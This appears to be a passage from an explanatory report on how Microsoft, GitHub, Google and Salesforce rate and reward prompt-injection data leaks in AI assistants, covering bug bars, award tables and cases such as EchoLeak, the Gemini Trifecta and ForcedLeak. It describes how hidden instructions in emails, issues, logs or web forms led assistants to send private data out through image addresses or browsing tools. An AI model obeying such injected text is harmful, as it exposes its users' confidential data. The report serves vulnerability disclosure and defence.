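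A replacement for CVSS would have to displace a standard that many other rules rely on. The payment card industry adopted CVSS in 2007 and required merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Version 3.0 became an international standard in 2016. Companies also use CVSS for databases, routers and office software, so a separate scale for AI would leave them with no way to rank a leak in an AI assistant against a flaw in a firewall.

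FIRST's user guide for CVSS version 3.1 already lets anyone add a group of metrics for a particular field, as long as they leave the existing metrics and formulas alone and list the new values in a separate vector. A group of AI metrics could record how often an injection succeeded, which data the assistant could reach and whether it could act without approval. The ordinary score would remain comparable with everyone else's.

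Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numeric score to help an organisation choose how urgently to act. EchoLeak's CVE record includes some SSVC values: no known exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and partial technical impact. OWASP's AIVSS team is developing an SSVC method to supplement its scores for AI agents.

Much of the trouble comes from using the base score to measure risk, which FIRST says it cannot do alone. Customers are supposed to adjust it with environmental metrics, which describe their own circumstances. For example, a law firm could record that confidentiality is unusually important to it. Under version 3.1, this raises the confidentiality value in NVD's vector from 0.56 to 0.84 and the score from 7.5 to 9.3. That matches Microsoft's score, even though the firm leaves Scope unchanged and records no integrity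 loss.

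## What do Microsoft and GitHub pay for?

Microsoft rates each report Critical, Important, Moderate or Low using its bug bar, a published table of severity levels. The bounty depends largely on this rating, not on a CVSS score. GitHub belongs to Microsoft but runs its own program with different rules about which leaks qualify for a bounty, so a leak that would earn thousands of dollars from one company might earn nothing from the other.

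### Microsoft's bug bar for AI

Microsoft has separate bug bars for Windows, online services and AI systems. The AI bug bar defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that make a model generate unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact", and Microsoft bases the rating on that impact.

| What the attacker can do | What the victim must do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
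| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing | Critical |
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Click once or more | Important |
| Influence the model's output, with no further effect | Not specified | None given |
| Extract the system prompt | Not specified | Not a vulnerability |

This is much simpler than CVSS. An assessor has to decide whether the attacker got another user's data and whether the victim had to click. The assessor doesn't have to consider security authorities or the integrity of Copilot's answer, which Microsoft and NVD disagreed about when scoring EchoLeak.

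The table also doesn't account for how sensitive the data is. A zero-click leak is Critical whether it exposes a lunch invitation or the payroll. Microsoft does consider sensitivity in a related category called input extraction, in which an attacker questions a model and gets it to reveal what another user typed. Such a leak is Important if the text was confidential and Low if it was general or public. Leaking a confidential message through input extraction is therefore rated one step below leaking it by sending the victim's assistant an email.

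Microsoft describes the ratings as guidelines and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

### How the definition changed

Microsoft introduced the AI bug bar in August 2023 and at first avoided the term "prompt injection". *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* called the problem "command injection" instead, for two reasons. Getting text into a prompt was a vulnerability only if the text substantially changed what the model did, and a specially crafted image could have the same effect as injected text.

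Microsoft classed command injection as a type of inference manipulation, a category for attacks that changed a model's response to a request without changing the model. It did not accept cases where only the attacker saw the altered response. It rated cases higher when other users saw the response, or when the response affected decisions about them.

The 2023 wording came fairly close to treating the model following injected instructions as the flaw, with harm to other users determining its severity. By July 2024 the emphasis had moved to what an attacker could achieve through the injection, such as harming other users. Microsoft's Andrew Paverd made this point on The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* (2024) when asked about people posting screenshots of misbehaving chatbots. The current bug bar includes this in its definition, which is the disclosure view with privileged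 actions added.

By contrast, Microsoft has become less receptive to reports of leaked system prompts. In 2023 it listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how confidential the prompt was. When it opened a bounty program for Bing's AI features that October, it accepted findings that revealed Bing's internal workings and prompts, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities*. In 2026 Microsoft rejected John Russell's Copilot reports, including a system-prompt finding that would have had a better case in 2023.

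### A one-click leak rated Critical

SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that Varonis found, let an attacker take another user's data if the victim clicked a link once. The bug bar's table lists that kind of flaw as Important, but Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical, according to The Next Web.

The CVSS scores were lower. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NVD. For a serious loss of confidentiality, the CVSS formula produces 6.5 if user interaction is required and 7.5 if it isn't, so the two may have disagreed about whether the click counted as user interaction. A reader could find SearchLeak described as medium, high or critical, and work out a rating of Important from Microsoft's own table.

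Several things might explain the higher rating. Microsoft says it considers ease of exploitation, and the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so the victim had little reason for suspicion and link filters were unlikely to block it. The stolen mail could include login codes, which might let an attacker do more than read. Microsoft also has a bug bar for online services, which may have led to a different rating. Researchers therefore can't rely on a one-click leak being rated Important. The higher rating helped the researchers in this case, since Microsoft often pays twice as much for a Critical flaw as for an Important one.

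### The Copilot award table

Microsoft's standing bounty program for Copilot covers the consumer product. Under the rules in force in May 2026, set out in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, it covered Copilot on the web, in the Edge browser, in Windows, in the mobile apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram, all tested with a personal account. The award depended on the type of vulnerability, its severity and the quality of the report. These are the rows a prompt-injection data leak might plausibly fall under, with the amounts for a report of the highest quality:

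| Type of vulnerability | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| SQL injection and command injection | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

If a report fits more than one row, Microsoft pays the highest award for which it qualifies. A zero-click leak in consumer Copilot that works like EchoLeak, with the data leaving in an image address, is Critical under the bug bar, but the bug bar doesn't determine the award amount.

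Prompt-injection leaks most obviously belong in the inference manipulation row, because Microsoft assigns prompt injection to that class. Awards in that row are tied for the lowest in the table with those for flaws such as cross-site scripting.

Information disclosure fits at least as well. In 2023 Microsoft distinguished flaws that directly reveal data from those that only let an attacker infer something about it, and copying an email into a web address reveals it directly. Microsoft also called EchoLeak an information disclosure vulnerability in the title of its CVE record. Classified this way, the leak would earn $12,000.

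The case for the higher payment, in the $20,000 command injection row, rests on CVE wording, which is weak evidence. Microsoft describes EchoLeak as "AI command injection" in its CVE text, and Intruder lists another Microsoft 365 Copilot leak whose description contains the words "command injection". But in 2023 Microsoft used that term to mean prompt injection, and in its bounty rules from late 2024 it still wrote "AI Command/Prompt Injection" as if the two were the same. The row in the award table pairs command injection with SQL injection, which suggests that it covers the older kind of flaw, where a program passes an attacker's text to a database or operating system as a command.

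Code injection should apply only if the injected text causes the attacker's code to run. An image address does not do this, but an attack on an agent that can run programs might qualify. Improper access control is a poor fit because the access checks all work in an EchoLeak-style attack.

So $12,000 looks like the best-supported figure, but Microsoft has not published which row it uses for these leaks. The choice between inference manipulation and command injection alone changes the award by a factor of 2.5. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* allow a researcher who thinks Microsoft chose the wrong row to ask for one re-review within 30 days, and the second decision is final.

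In the same table, Microsoft offered up to $1,000 for Moderate inference manipulation, but the AI bug bar doesn't rate any form of prompt injection as Moderate. The rating could come from the online services bug bar, which Microsoft added to the program in February 2025. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025) announced both that change and payments for Moderate reports, on the grounds that even moderate flaws can have significant implications. Microsoft generally closes Moderate cases without a fix, so a researcher could conceivably be paid for a flaw that stays in the product.

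### Prompt injection used to pay more

Inference manipulation used to rank higher in the award table. When the program opened in October 2023, a Critical case paid up to $15,000. Microsoft raised its awards in November 2024, bringing that maximum to $30,000. The table then had only three rows, all for flaws specific to AI, and all paid the same.

In early 2025 Microsoft added conventional flaws such as code injection, authentication problems and cross-site scripting to its Copilot bounty program. Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* lists eleven new categories. By May 2026 the highest award for inference manipulation had dropped to $8,000, and only code injection and deserialization flaws, in which a program rebuilds an object from data an attacker has tampered with, could earn $30,000. The program's revision history records changes to the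 award table in January and May 2025 without giving the amounts, so the cut probably came in one of those months.

It may not have reduced every payment immediately. Microsoft (2025) said in April 2025 that it would keep a 100% multiplier on all Copilot awards, which doubles them. The May 2026 rules don't mention a multiplier.

The new ranking of rewards resembles the technique view. An injection that leads to running code earns the code injection reward, while one that only changes an answer earns the lowest reward or nothing. The reward for the most common kind of leak, in which the model reads private text and writes it somewhere an outsider can see, now depends heavily on whether Microsoft classifies it as inference manipulation or something else.

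### Complete and incomplete reports

The amounts above date from before October 20, 2026, when Microsoft replaced its three quality levels with the grades Complete and Not Complete. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* explains the old levels. A low-quality report contained enough information to reproduce the flaw but no reliable demonstration. A medium-quality report added a reliable, minimal demonstration, and a high-quality report also included a correct analysis of how the attack worked.

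Under the old table, a low-quality report of Critical information disclosure in consumer Copilot earned $4,000, a third of the full award. In the programs for which Microsoft has published new tables, a Not Complete report earns a tenth of the full award.

This could be hard on people who report prompt injection, because an injection that works for the researcher may fail when Microsoft's engineers try it. A Complete report must also include a reliable demonstration, which under the old definition had to reproduce the flaw "within a reasonable period of time". If an attack succeeds once in five attempts, the engineers can probably confirm it in a few minutes, and a sensible assessor would call that reliable enough. But Microsoft doesn't give a minimum success rate.

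### What covers the enterprise version?

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that companies use, which the consumer program does not cover. Microsoft ran a separate program for it from February 17 to March 18, 2026, as part of its live hacking event, Zero Day Quest, and only event participants could earn awards. The program covered Copilot in Outlook, Teams, Word, Excel, PowerPoint, SharePoint and OneDrive, among other places. Microsoft paid nothing for reports of moderate severity.

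That year's Zero Day Quest, which covered Microsoft's cloud services as well as AI, drew nearly 700 reports and paid $2.3 million in total, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. That is an average of about $3,300 per report, including any that earned nothing.

The event is over, and it is not entirely clear which program now covers enterprise Copilot. The closest standing program is Microsoft's *M365 Bounty Program*, revised on October 22, 2026. Its product list includes the online versions of Outlook, Exchange, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive, but not Copilot. It has no row for inference manipulation, and it rates severity using only the online services bug bar.

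A leak through Copilot might still qualify. The M365 program accepts flaws in a supporting resource if they affect one of the listed services, and a Copilot leak can expose mail held in Exchange or files held in SharePoint. But Microsoft defines a supporting resource as something core to the service's operation, and Outlook works without Copilot. Still, the consumer program's late-2024 rules sent flaws in "Copilot related online services" to the M365 program, so Microsoft has previously treated that program as the right place for them.

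A flaw that falls outside the M365 program may still be eligible for an award. In December 2025 Microsoft announced a policy called "In Scope by Default", which makes a critical flaw eligible if it has a direct and demonstrable effect on any of the company's online services. Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) says this holds even where no dedicated program exists, and that new services are covered from the day of release. The *Bounty Program Guidelines* now contain a Standard Award Policy that also pays for Important flaws. This policy names information disclosure as an eligible impact and lists the AI bug bar among the tables for judging severity.

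The next table compares the highest listed awards for a Critical report.

| Program | Information disclosure | Command injection | Inference manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Copilot, May 2026 | $12,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, event participants only, February to March 2026 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| M365 program, since October 22, 2026 | $12,000 | $12,000 | No row |
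| Standard Award Policy, as of November 2026 | $5,000 | No separate row | No separate row |

A complete report of a new leak like EchoLeak should therefore earn at least $5,000, or $12,000 if Microsoft accepts that it affects a listed service. If the leak needs a click and Microsoft follows its bug bar, those amounts fall to $2,500 and $6,000. Microsoft can pay more at its discretion. Still, the listed awards for the enterprise product are no higher than those for the consumer one, and may be lower. This is odd, because a leak from the enterprise product can expose a whole company's files.

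ITPro reports that since the fallback policy began, Microsoft has received more than 300 additional reports and awarded more than $800,000 for flaws that would not have qualified before. Microsoft hasn't said how many involved Copilot.

### What Microsoft excludes

A leak can meet the bug bar's definition and still earn nothing, because each program has a list of exclusions. Microsoft says the findings on these lists "typically" do not earn awards, so it can still pay for them.

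The broadest exclusion covers patterns or categories of vulnerability for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". The M365 page lists three examples, none of them about AI, and says the list is incomplete. The Copilot pages give no examples. The clause can't be meant to exclude every prompt injection, because the consumer program offers bounties for inference manipulation. Read literally, though, it could, since Microsoft is certainly looking for broad defences against prompt injection. The clause more plausibly covers narrower patterns. For example, if Microsoft were redesigning how Copilot displays images, it could decline further reports of leaks through images until the work was done. Researchers have no way to know in advance which patterns are excluded.

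A related rule requires that Microsoft did not already know about the flaw, but the *Guidelines* are inconsistent about it. The eligibility criteria exclude anything "otherwise known by" Microsoft. Under the FAQ on the same page, however, the first outside report of a flaw known only internally is still eligible if Microsoft has not yet released a fix. A researcher who lost an award this way could cite the more generous FAQ version.

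The exclusions cover injections that harm only the attacker (as in the Russell dispute), attempts to reveal the system prompt, and cases where a model only simulates running code. They mostly repeat what the bug bar implies.

The exclusion of agents that users build themselves matters more. Microsoft's rules for the Zero Day Quest program excluded flaws in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation". The consumer program has a wider exclusion for user-created content and applications. If a company builds an agent on Microsoft's platform, connects it to a customer database and lets it answer email from strangers, a leak may result from the company's choices, and Microsoft can reasonably say it is not responsible for them. But the agent's model also can't reliably tell the company's instructions from a stranger's, a weakness the company did not choose and cannot repair.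 The word "insecure" leaves unclear how to divide the blame when both Microsoft and the company contributed to a leak.

Microsoft also pays nothing for problems that it addresses by changing only the documentation. In the filename dispute with Tenable, for example, Microsoft could have accepted the report as a vulnerability, added a warning about filenames to its documentation, and owed nothing under this rule. A finding's eligibility therefore depends partly on how Microsoft decides to respond to the report.

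Some exclusions concern the researcher's conduct. Anyone who imposes a deadline for the fix at any point in the case forfeits the bounty, although many security researchers routinely set such deadlines, typically 90 days.

If the same flaw appears in several products and each needs a separate fix, Microsoft calls the cases variants and may pay up to ten awards. A researcher who found one leak that worked in the Outlook, Teams and Word versions of Copilot could be paid for each version if each needed its own fix.

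### GitHub's rules for Copilot

Microsoft's *Guidelines* direct reports about GitHub to GitHub, which refers reports about the Copilot Chat extension for Visual Studio Code to Microsoft. None of the Microsoft programs described above names that extension, so it's unclear what a leak like the one Tenable reported would have earned if Microsoft had accepted it.

GitHub's own program covers Copilot on github.com, the command-line version, and the coding agent, which can take on a task in a project and propose the finished changes. GitHub says it already knows that text in issues, comments and files can influence Copilot, including text that people can't see. A report that demonstrates only this influence is ineligible. It may become eligible if the researcher shows a concrete effect, and GitHub lists these:

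- gaining privileges, or bypassing an authorisation rule or policy
- exposing data from another customer or another repository (a project's store of code)
- performing an action without a confirmation that the product requires, or in a way that bypasses a safety control.

In its bug bar, Microsoft focuses on whose data the attacker took, while GitHub focuses more on whether the assistant crossed a limit that GitHub enforces. GitHub defines that limit separately for each product.

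For the coding agent, the limit is the repository it is working in. GitHub expects that people can steer the agent through the text of an issue, and does not pay for reports of this. It may pay if the agent reaches a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment, or if its changes are merged without the human review that the repository requires. An injected instruction that made the agent send code to an outside server would cross the limit, even though the agent was allowed to read the code.

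GitHub's rule for its MCP server, which connects other companies' AI programs to GitHub, is much less favourable to researchers. Suppose a developer asks an AI program to summarise the issues in a public project. One issue contains hidden instructions, and the program follows them, fetching files from the developer's private repository and posting them in public. This leak of private data to an outsider would be at least Important under Microsoft's bug bar, but it is ineligible under GitHub's rule because the server returned only what the developer's own access token could reach. To earn an award, a researcher must show the server returning data, or performing an action, that the token should not allow.

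This is the same permissions argument, with the same weakness. GitHub has a better excuse than Microsoft had with EchoLeak, because Microsoft built all of Copilot, including the part that displayed the image. The MCP server receives requests from a program that GitHub may not have written, and it can't detect whether the developer or a hidden instruction prompted them. Still, exposure across repositories may be eligible under the general rules, and a researcher who read only those rules would expect to be paid.

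GitHub explained its reasoning in a 2026 post, *Raising the bar*. The post describes a model of shared responsibility, in which users are responsible for deciding which repositories, issues and code to trust. If an attack requires the victim to seek out hostile content, "the security boundary is the user's decision to trust that content". One of the post's examples is prompt injection through content that the user chose to feed to an AI tool.

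That works for a developer who downloads a stranger's project and asks an assistant to explain it. It works less well when the assistant chooses what to read. Anyone can open an issue in many public projects, and a maintainer who asks Copilot to summarize this week's issues hasn't decided to trust each person who wrote one. EchoLeak's victim made no decision about the attacker's email. GitHub could still accept some of these reports, because it says it wants to hear about attacks that bypass a real security control without requiring the user to actively trust malicious content. CamoLeak, which exposed secrets from private repositories, would probably still qualify under that rule.

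GitHub also tightened its standard of proof in the same post. It now considers a report incomplete if the researcher claims that a flaw "could lead to" something but doesn't demonstrate it. Researchers whose findings lead to a fix but pose no significant risk receive GitHub merchandise instead of money.

### GitHub's new prices

In July 2026 GitHub went further and split its program in two. It had a growing queue of reports, and it wanted to reduce the number of low-effort and AI-generated ones. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, described the result as one public scheme and one private. The private scheme, which GitHub calls its VIP program, is open by invitation to researchers with a good record. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) gives the awards for reports made from July 27, 2026:

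| Severity | Public program | VIP program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public bounty payouts are at most half of what they were, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A Critical report previously earned $20,000 to $30,000, and sometimes more.

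To qualify for GitHub's VIP program, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Someone who reports two High leaks through the public program earns $10,000 in total and qualifies, and would then earn $20,000 for the next one. Within each program, GitHub's rewards depend only on severity, which avoids the uncertainty over which row of Microsoft's table applies. But GitHub pays an established researcher four times as much as a newcomer for the same leak, although the harm to users is the same.

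GitHub also limits how many reports newcomers can send. It takes reports through HackerOne, which gives each researcher a "signal" score based on the quality of their past reports. Researchers below GitHub's threshold get up to four submissions to establish a record. A newcomer can use these up on reports that show Copilot following hidden text but don't show any data leaving, which GitHub has said it will not pay for.

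GitHub does not object to researchers using AI, as long as a person checks the findings first. Microsoft's terms, last updated on November 20, 2026, similarly allow it to suspend people who submit large numbers of reports that no human has validated, though it has not divided its program by reputation as GitHub has. Smaller projects have fewer options. ITPro reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, closed its bounty program after receiving dozens of reports that contained no real vulnerability.

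## What do Google and Salesforce pay for?

Google publishes its maximum reward for a prompt-injection data leak, but Salesforce does not seem to. Both companies sell assistants that read strangers' text alongside customers' private records, and researchers have found ways to extract those records.

### Google's AI program

Google announced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program on October 6, 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). It had paid for AI flaws since 2023, but through a program for what it calls abuse risks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google says a security vulnerability has a loophole that needs fixing, while an abuse risk is often inherent in the feature. It therefore expects to keep the feature and add protections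 against large-scale misuse.

Prompt injection fits that description fairly well on the limitation view, but the 2025 program classifies a completed leak differently. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists two security categories (S1 and S2) and six abuse categories (A1 to A6). The security categories are rogue actions, which change a victim's account or data, and sensitive data exfiltration. The abuse categories include stealing a model's parameters, helping someone run a phishing attack, and persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment. By Google's definitions, a leak of private data is now among the problems that need a fix, though the category alone doesn't determine what kind of fix Google will choose.

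Google's AI bug bounty covers only flaws in which interaction with a language model or other generative AI is an integral part of the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. If a stranger could open someone's saved Gemini conversations by changing a number in a web address, the flaw might expose the same private text as a prompt-injection leak, but the model would have played no part in it. The report would presumably go to one of Google's older programs.

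A single panel reviews the reports and pays the highest award available under either the security or the abuse table, so researchers don't have to worry much about choosing the wrong category.

### Why prompt injection is both excluded and eligible

When the program launched, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and alignment issues were not eligible, but attacks that leak sensitive information were. These rules seem contradictory, because most such attacks on an assistant start with a prompt injection.

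Google considers a prompt injection separately from its result. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, presented by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo at the 2026 hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes the program as covering data exfiltration and rogue actions "caused by indirect prompt injection". Google excludes injections that only make the model produce unwanted content.

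If a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation makes Gemini send the week's appointments to a stranger, Google considers that a data leak and may pay for the report. If it only makes Gemini answer in insulting verse, Google treats it as a content problem and wants the user to report it through the product's feedback function. Google's decision on ASCII smuggling was consistent with this distinction, since the researcher had shown no stolen data, although he reported it a few weeks before the program began.

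Google says it keeps content problems out of the bounty program so that it can pay quickly for security flaws, and because reports about content should include details that the feedback function can collect, such as which model produced the answer and in what context. An engineer who receives only a screenshot of an offensive answer may not be able to work out why the model gave it. With a leak, someone can check whether the private data reached the researcher's server.

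Google's security staff gave another reason in a different setting. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not a technical problem that "you 'solve' and move on". A company that believes this can't sensibly promise money for each new wording that Gemini obeys, but it can for each new way of getting data out, because there are fewer of those and engineers can usually address them.

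Google, like Microsoft in its bug bar, judges an injection by its effect, but it also requires that the leak happen without the user's approval. This condition is easy to apply in a case like EchoLeak, where the victim approved nothing, and fairly easy when a dialog box names the file and the recipient and the user agrees. It is harder to apply in cases between these, such as when a person clicks a link to read a web page. They have taken part in the attack, but have hardly approved the transfer of their mailbox. If the panel reads "approval" to mean agreement to the disclosure itself, a one-click leak remains eligible. That seems the better reading, because otherwise an attacker who fooled the victim would relieve Google of responsibility.

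### What a Gemini leak could earn

The maximum award depends on the product as well as the harm. Google has three tiers:

- Flagship products are the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail.
- Standard products include the AI features in less central Workspace applications, in AI Studio (a tool for developers) and in Jules (a coding agent).
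- The last tier, called "other", covers most of Google's remaining AI integrations, with some exceptions.

These are the maximum base awards for the two security categories, as SecurityWeek reported them at the launch:

| Harm | Flagship | Standard | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

Google can pay more than the base award for an outstanding report, using the same report multipliers as in its other programs. Infosecurity Magazine gives the maximum for one issue as $30,000, which is 1.5 times the top base award. If Google applied the same multiplier to a data leak, the maximum would be $22,500.

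For its flagship products, Google can pay a third more for a report of a rogue action than for a report of a leak, while Microsoft gives both the same severity rating. Google may pay more because an attacker who can change an account can do lasting damage, for example by deleting files or adding a forwarding rule. However, a leak is not obviously less harmful, because victims can often undo changes to an account, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical record or an unannounced merger.

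Some attacks both leak private data and make an assistant do something its user didn't ask for, such as when injected text makes it email a contract to a stranger. A researcher could argue that the email also changed the victim's account by leaving a new message in it. This argument is a little weak, but making it does no harm because the panel pays the highest award available.

Google's maximum of $15,000 is somewhat more than the $12,000 Microsoft would likely pay for a zero-click leak from the consumer version of Copilot. The difference may be larger for business products. Google's highest tier includes Gmail and the other core Workspace applications, which both companies and individuals use, while a leak from Microsoft's enterprise Copilot could earn as little as $5,000, depending on which program accepts it. However, Google's panel can pay less than the maximum, and a researcher can't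 calculate in advance how much less.

A report can also earn nothing if Google already knew about the problem. Google's first criteria for AI reports included this rule (Google, 2023). Like Microsoft's similar exclusion, the rule presumably covers specific exfiltration channels that someone has already reported, not prompt injection in general.

### The Gemini Trifecta

In late September 2025, shortly before the program opened, Tenable disclosed three flaws that it called the Gemini Trifecta. Google has fixed all three. They affected different parts of Gemini, and the new rules would probably not treat them all the same.

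The first was in Cloud Assist, which helps customers manage systems on Google Cloud. It can use Gemini to summarise logs, which record requests from anyone. An attacker could send the customer's system a request containing text that Gemini would read when it summarised the log. The second was in search personalisation, in which Gemini uses a person's past searches as background for its answers. A malicious website could add searches to that history, and Gemini would later treat them as the person's own.

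The third flaw was an exfiltration channel through Gemini's browsing tool, which fetched web pages. An injected instruction could put private information into the request that the tool sent to an attacker's server.

Tenable found that Google already tried to prevent leaks by filtering or restricting images and links in Gemini's answers, redirecting links through a google.com address and cutting suspicious answers short. Gemini also sometimes detected an injection and refused to respond. These measures would have interfered with an attack like EchoLeak, which needed the victim's browser to load an image. They did not stop leaks through the browsing tool, because the tool made the request itself and Gemini didn't have to display anything.

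A leak through the browsing tool closely fits Google's data exfiltration category. If it took data from a Gemini app user, the maximum reward would be $15,000. The search history flaw is harder to classify because adding false searches doesn't by itself take any data. A researcher who reported only this flaw might have to argue that it persistently manipulated the victim's AI environment, which is an abuse category. Combined with the browsing tool, the flaw becomes part of a data leak.

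Cloud Assist might belong not in the AI program but in the separate program Google has had for Google Cloud since October 2024. Google (2025) gave that program's highest award as $151,515, about ten times the maximum for a leak under the AI rules. That award is for a flaw with very serious consequences, and a leaked log summary would probably earn much less. Still, the award for a leak could depend more on which part of Google the product belongs to than on how the leak works.

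No award for the Trifecta seems to be public, and any payment would have followed the older rules. There is better evidence that Google paid for other prompt-injection data leaks, well before it had a program with a category for them. In the same 2025 post, Google described an invitation-only hacking event at which researchers submitted 35 reports on its language-model products and earned more than $87,000. One of the two submissions it named was "Hacking Google Bard - From Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration", which is also the title of Johann Rehberger's write-up of a leak from the assistant that Google later renamed Gemini.

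New paths for prompt injection keep appearing as Google connects Gemini to more sources of text. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes research by the security company SafeBreach in which the injected text arrived in notifications on an Android phone. Anyone who can message the phone's owner can trigger a notification.

### What Google has paid

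In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received over 150 reports and paid a little more than $55,000. That averages roughly $370 per report, including those that earned nothing. One report in six, or about 25, led to what Google called key improvements. Google did not define the term, so it could cover anything from a better filter to a redesigned feature.

Invited researchers earned far more. The event with 35 reports paid about $2,500 for each. Google's first event devoted to AI, held in Tokyo in April 2025, drew more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, or about $5,700 per report, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Events admit only people with a good record, while the public program receives reports from everyone, so these averages don't fairly compare the flaws themselves. They suggest that a small group of specialists finds much of what Google considers worth paying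 for.

For 2025 as a whole, Google paid $17.1 million across all its programs. Press reports agree that about $890,000 of this was for AI flaws, around 5% of the total, but they disagree about the new program's share:

- TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000 for the new program and $890,000 for AI flaws altogether.
- heise online's *Google* gives $390,000 and the same overall figure.
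- SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the entire $890,000 to the AI program.

The shorter version of Google's review doesn't give a figure for the AI program. SecurityWeek's reading is the least likely of the three, unless it counts payments made before the program existed. The program opened in October, after Google's Tokyo event. If it paid between $350,000 and $390,000, then $500,000 to $540,000 went to AI researchers under earlier arrangements, and the Tokyo event could account for most of that. The $40,000 difference between TechRadar and heise online is less than the maximum for three flagship leaks, too small to affect this conclusion.

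SecurityWeek reported at the October launch that researchers had earned more than $430,000 to date for flaws in Google's AI products. But the first year's $55,000 and Tokyo's $400,000 add up to $455,000, not counting the earlier event. Google may have left some event payments out of the October total.

None of these figures shows how much Google paid for prompt-injection data leaks, or whether it typically pays $15,000 or $1,500 for one. The AI total includes other categories, such as rogue actions. It may also exclude some Gemini flaws, since heise online's account of the Android program mentions researchers who used errors in Gemini to get past a phone's lock screen.

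### Rule changes in 2026

Google made large changes to its other bounty programs in 2026, mostly because AI tools had made it so easy to find and report flaws. Google says its Chrome program had received more reports by March than in all of 2025. The company then changed the rules to focus on reports it considered more useful.

In 2025, Google added reward categories for flaws in Chrome's AI features, which can read whatever page the user has open, including pages written by strangers. SecurityWeek reported that individual Chrome awards might fall, and that Google was ending some bonuses for conventional browser flaws, specifically remote code execution and arbitrary reading and writing of memory. A complete attack that breaks out of the browser could still earn $250,000, and Google expected to pay more in total than the year before.

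In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its program for open-source software. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Google had already complained in March about AI-generated reports of bugs that did not exist.

The AI program does not seem to have changed in a comparable way. It may have been better prepared, because from the start Google required researchers to verify their own reports and to explain a clear threat in plain language. Leaks are also easier to screen for false reports, because a language model can easily write a convincing description of an imaginary flaw in code, but it is harder to fake the arrival of a test account's private email on an outside server. Kotheimer and Di Bartolo said that running the program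 had taught Google how to get useful information to its product teams while keeping good relations with researchers.

### ForcedLeak

The best-known leak from a Salesforce product began with an ordinary sales form. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records about customers and "leads", people who might become customers. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that a feature called Web-to-Lead lets a company collect people's details through a form on its public website or at a conference. Each submission becomes a record in the CRM.

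The form's Description field accepted up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. That is around 7,000 words, much more than most requests for a sales call need. Noma Security, which found ForcedLeak, used this field to place instructions in the CRM system without having an account there.

The instructions in the new lead's record took effect only when an employee asked an Agentforce agent to process the lead. The agent followed them along with the employee's request. It looked up sensitive information about leads in the CRM system and put it into the address of an image, so that requesting the image sent the information to an outside server. This was a zero-click leak because the employee had only used the agent in the normal way.

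Salesforce's content security policy should have prevented the last step, because it allowed requests only to approved domains. But one of these domains had expired and, according to The Hacker News (2025), was available for as little as $5. The policy still allowed requests to that domain, whoever bought it.

Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, which found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of the same attack. Both attacks sent data out in an image address through a gap in a list of approved sites. Salesforce's gap was simpler, and the company could have found it by checking who owned each domain on its list.

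Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. According to Nudge Security, Salesforce fixed the flaw on September 8, and it was made public on September 25. The fix took six weeks, which was faster than the five months Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak.

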